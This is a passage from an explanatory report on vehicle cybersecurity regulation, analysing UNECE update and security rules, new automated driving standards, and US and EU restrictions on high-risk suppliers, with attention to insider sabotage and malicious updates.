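| **32.1** | Someone manipulates the vehicle's hardware | Measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access |

The mitigation for a tricked engineer is good, because an attacker who deceives her can make her do only what her account allows. The mitigation for staff abuse is little more than an instruction to reduce the risk of insider attack, with no mention of two-person approval or separated duties. The mitigation for entry 12.3 is better update procedures, which won't help much if someone corrupted the software before those procedures began. Measures against unauthorised access don't stop a depot technician from tampering with a sensor, because he is authorised to open the panel.

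The regulation partly remedies these weaknesses. If a listed mitigation isn't sufficient for a risk, the manufacturer must ensure that another appropriate one is in place. The regulation leaves the choice of measures open partly so that it doesn't go out of date, which is reasonable, but this makes the result depend a lot on the authority. A demanding authority could use the requirement to ask who can release an update alone, while a less demanding one could accept a general promise of "security controls".

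The rules also leave a gap around taxi operators. Manufacturers have to manage the risks from their suppliers, but an operator that buys the cars is a customer, so this duty does not cover it. According to UNECE, the UK pointed out in April 2026 that an attacker who breaks into an operator's systems could send unauthorised requests to an automated vehicle. The UK proposed that manufacturers should identify such risks and tell operators the minimum security for workstations that connect to an ADS. This would be useful, but it is a weaker safeguard than checking that operators comply.

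### Who checks the updates?

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) requires manufacturers of vehicles that permit software updates to have an approved system for managing those updates. The manufacturer must identify which vehicles an update is for, check that the update is compatible with them, and protect it against manipulation before and during the update process. The manufacturer must also have suitable processes for testing its software. If an update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software version or reach a safe state.

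Manufacturers also give regulated software an identification number, which should be unique for each version in each vehicle type, as UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* explains. This could help investigators work out which version was running when something went wrong, but not whether that version was safe.

These rules address tampering with an update much better than they address an update designed to cause harm. The NIS Cooperation Group therefore objects that manufacturers verify the content of their own updates, which leaves intentionally malicious ones inadequately covered. The group was thinking mainly of manufacturers under foreign pressure, but a hostile release manager could exploit the same gap if nobody else in the company checks her work.

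In its conclusions, however, the group lists a manipulated update among the scenarios that the approval rules address if companies apply them properly. This is consistent with the criticism if the conclusion refers to outsiders who tamper with an update and the criticism to the manufacturer itself, but the group doesn't make this distinction. It acknowledges that the approval system was created mainly for traffic safety. It also doubts that the organisations applying the rules have the resources to deal with attacks that a government may back.

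If an authority had to inspect every update, its inspectors would need the source code and the skill to understand it, security repairs would have to wait, and a well-hidden trigger could still get through. A more modest option would be for manufacturers to deposit each release's source code and build records with an independent body. Investigators could then rebuild a suspect version and compare it with the one in the cars, without relying on files the manufacturer might have changed. This would make an attack harder to deny, though it wouldn't prevent the first one.

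The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, is unlikely to fill the gap. According to the NIS Cooperation Group, it excludes vehicles because Regulation No. 155 already covers them. The Act does cover some components that companies sell separately.

### New rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum approved rules for automated driving systems in two nearly parallel versions, one for each of two international agreements. Bennett Jones, in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes one version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, and expects Canada to update its own standards in the coming years. The other version, UN Regulation No. 185, still has to get through an objection period, although press reports called the rules "adopted". Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it counts as adopted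 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months, by the end of January 2027. A UN official told AFP that he expected it to enter into force that month, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

Manufacturers will have to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, monitor it continuously and store safety-relevant data. The rules rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's representative explained in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). This probably helps against sabotage, because a fixed braking test can't reveal a trigger that nobody knows about. An assessor who reads a safety case can ask what happens if the person responsible for a safeguard is the attacker, but only if the assessor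 thinks of that question.

The forum's experts are still deciding which security problems companies must report. A proposal in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would broaden one entry from a compromised safety-relevant control unit to any cybersecurity threat to such a unit. It would also delete the entry for a manipulated ADS control channel. Deleting it may make it less clear whether a company must report an employee who misused a genuine remote command without breaking into any control unit.

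China has been preparing a mandatory national standard on the safety of automated driving systems. The drafters finished the version for final approval on 16 June 2026, according to 凤凰网科技. Under that version, when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must carry out a reasonable control strategy with its own local systems and may not leave the problem to remote staff. Of all these rules, this requirement applies most directly to an outage like the one in Wuhan, whether the cause is an attack or a fault. How much it helps will depend on what counts as "reasonable", because it changes little if a car may respond by stopping in the middle lane of a ring road.

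Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles instead of getting government approval before sale, as they must in Europe. The proposed BUILD America 250 Act would require makers of automated trucks to produce a safety case showing that their trucks are at least as safe as those without an automated driving system, according to UL Standards & Engagement. The organisation publishes the UL 4600 standard and promotes it as a way to meet that requirement, so it has an interest in the bill.

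### Should governments exclude risky suppliers?

The technical safeguards give little protection if the company that designs, builds and updates the car is acting under a hostile government's orders. Governments have therefore started to restrict who may supply vehicles and parts.

The EU has so far chosen a common method over a ban. The European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026), published in February, sets out how to assess suppliers of digital technology and reduce dependence on high-risk ones. The member states, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency have adopted it. The NIS Cooperation Group recommends, but does not require, that member states apply it to connected vehicles and have national rules that let them restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers from critical supply chains. On 20 January 2026 the Commission also proposed a revised Cybersecurity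 Act that deals with supply chain security, but it will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree to it.

The United States went further in January 2025, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on connected vehicles with links to China or Russia. Starting with model year 2027, it bans the import and sale of cars that contain certain communications or automated driving software from companies under either country's ownership, control or jurisdiction. A ban on communications hardware from these companies starts with model year 2030. Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new connected cars containing the covered technology in the United States, even if they build the cars there.

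As issued, the rule left out vehicles above 10,000 pounds, which include most buses and heavy trucks. It also didn't cover lidar and other automated driving hardware, or open-source software. It therefore wouldn't have applied to a Chinese bus like the one Ruter tested, or to a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils.

The argument for such restrictions is that a government can't order a supplier to misuse access the supplier doesn't have. Inspecting the supplier's products is a weaker defence, since a product that is harmless when inspected can later receive a harmful update.

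Excluding Chinese companies would reduce competition and probably raise prices, since China rose from the EU's eighth-largest supplier of vehicles in 2020 to its largest in 2024, according to the NIS Cooperation Group. Operators might also keep older, less safe vehicles for longer. The EU exports more vehicles than it imports, so retaliation by other countries could hurt it badly. China's government has accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and discriminating against Chinese companies. Some politicians may well support the restrictions mainly to protect domestic carmakers, but the security concern could still be valid.

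Restrictions based on a supplier's nationality also wouldn't have prevented most of the cases in which access to a company's own systems has caused damage. Davis Lu sabotaged his employer from inside the United States, Rivian sent out the wrong file by mistake, and Stellantis itself issued the Jeep update that cut the power. A company that complies with such restrictions may wrongly think it has dealt with the risk from insiders.

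The NIS Cooperation Group's narrower proposal would concentrate on driving computers, communications systems and control systems that can receive remote updates. This seems easier to justify than a ban on everything from a particular country, which would also cover parts such as seats. A high-risk supplier couldn't use a seat to stop a fleet, as it might use a modem.

The group also recommends using several suppliers. If half of a fleet's modems come from one company and half from another, coercing one supplier disables half the cars instead of all. This adds a second design to test and maintain, and makes it more likely that at least one of the two suppliers causes trouble. Examining updates before they reach the vehicle, as Ruter plans to do with its buses, reduces the danger from a coerced manufacturer, a disgruntled engineer and a faulty file, as long as the operator has people who can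 recognise a bad update.
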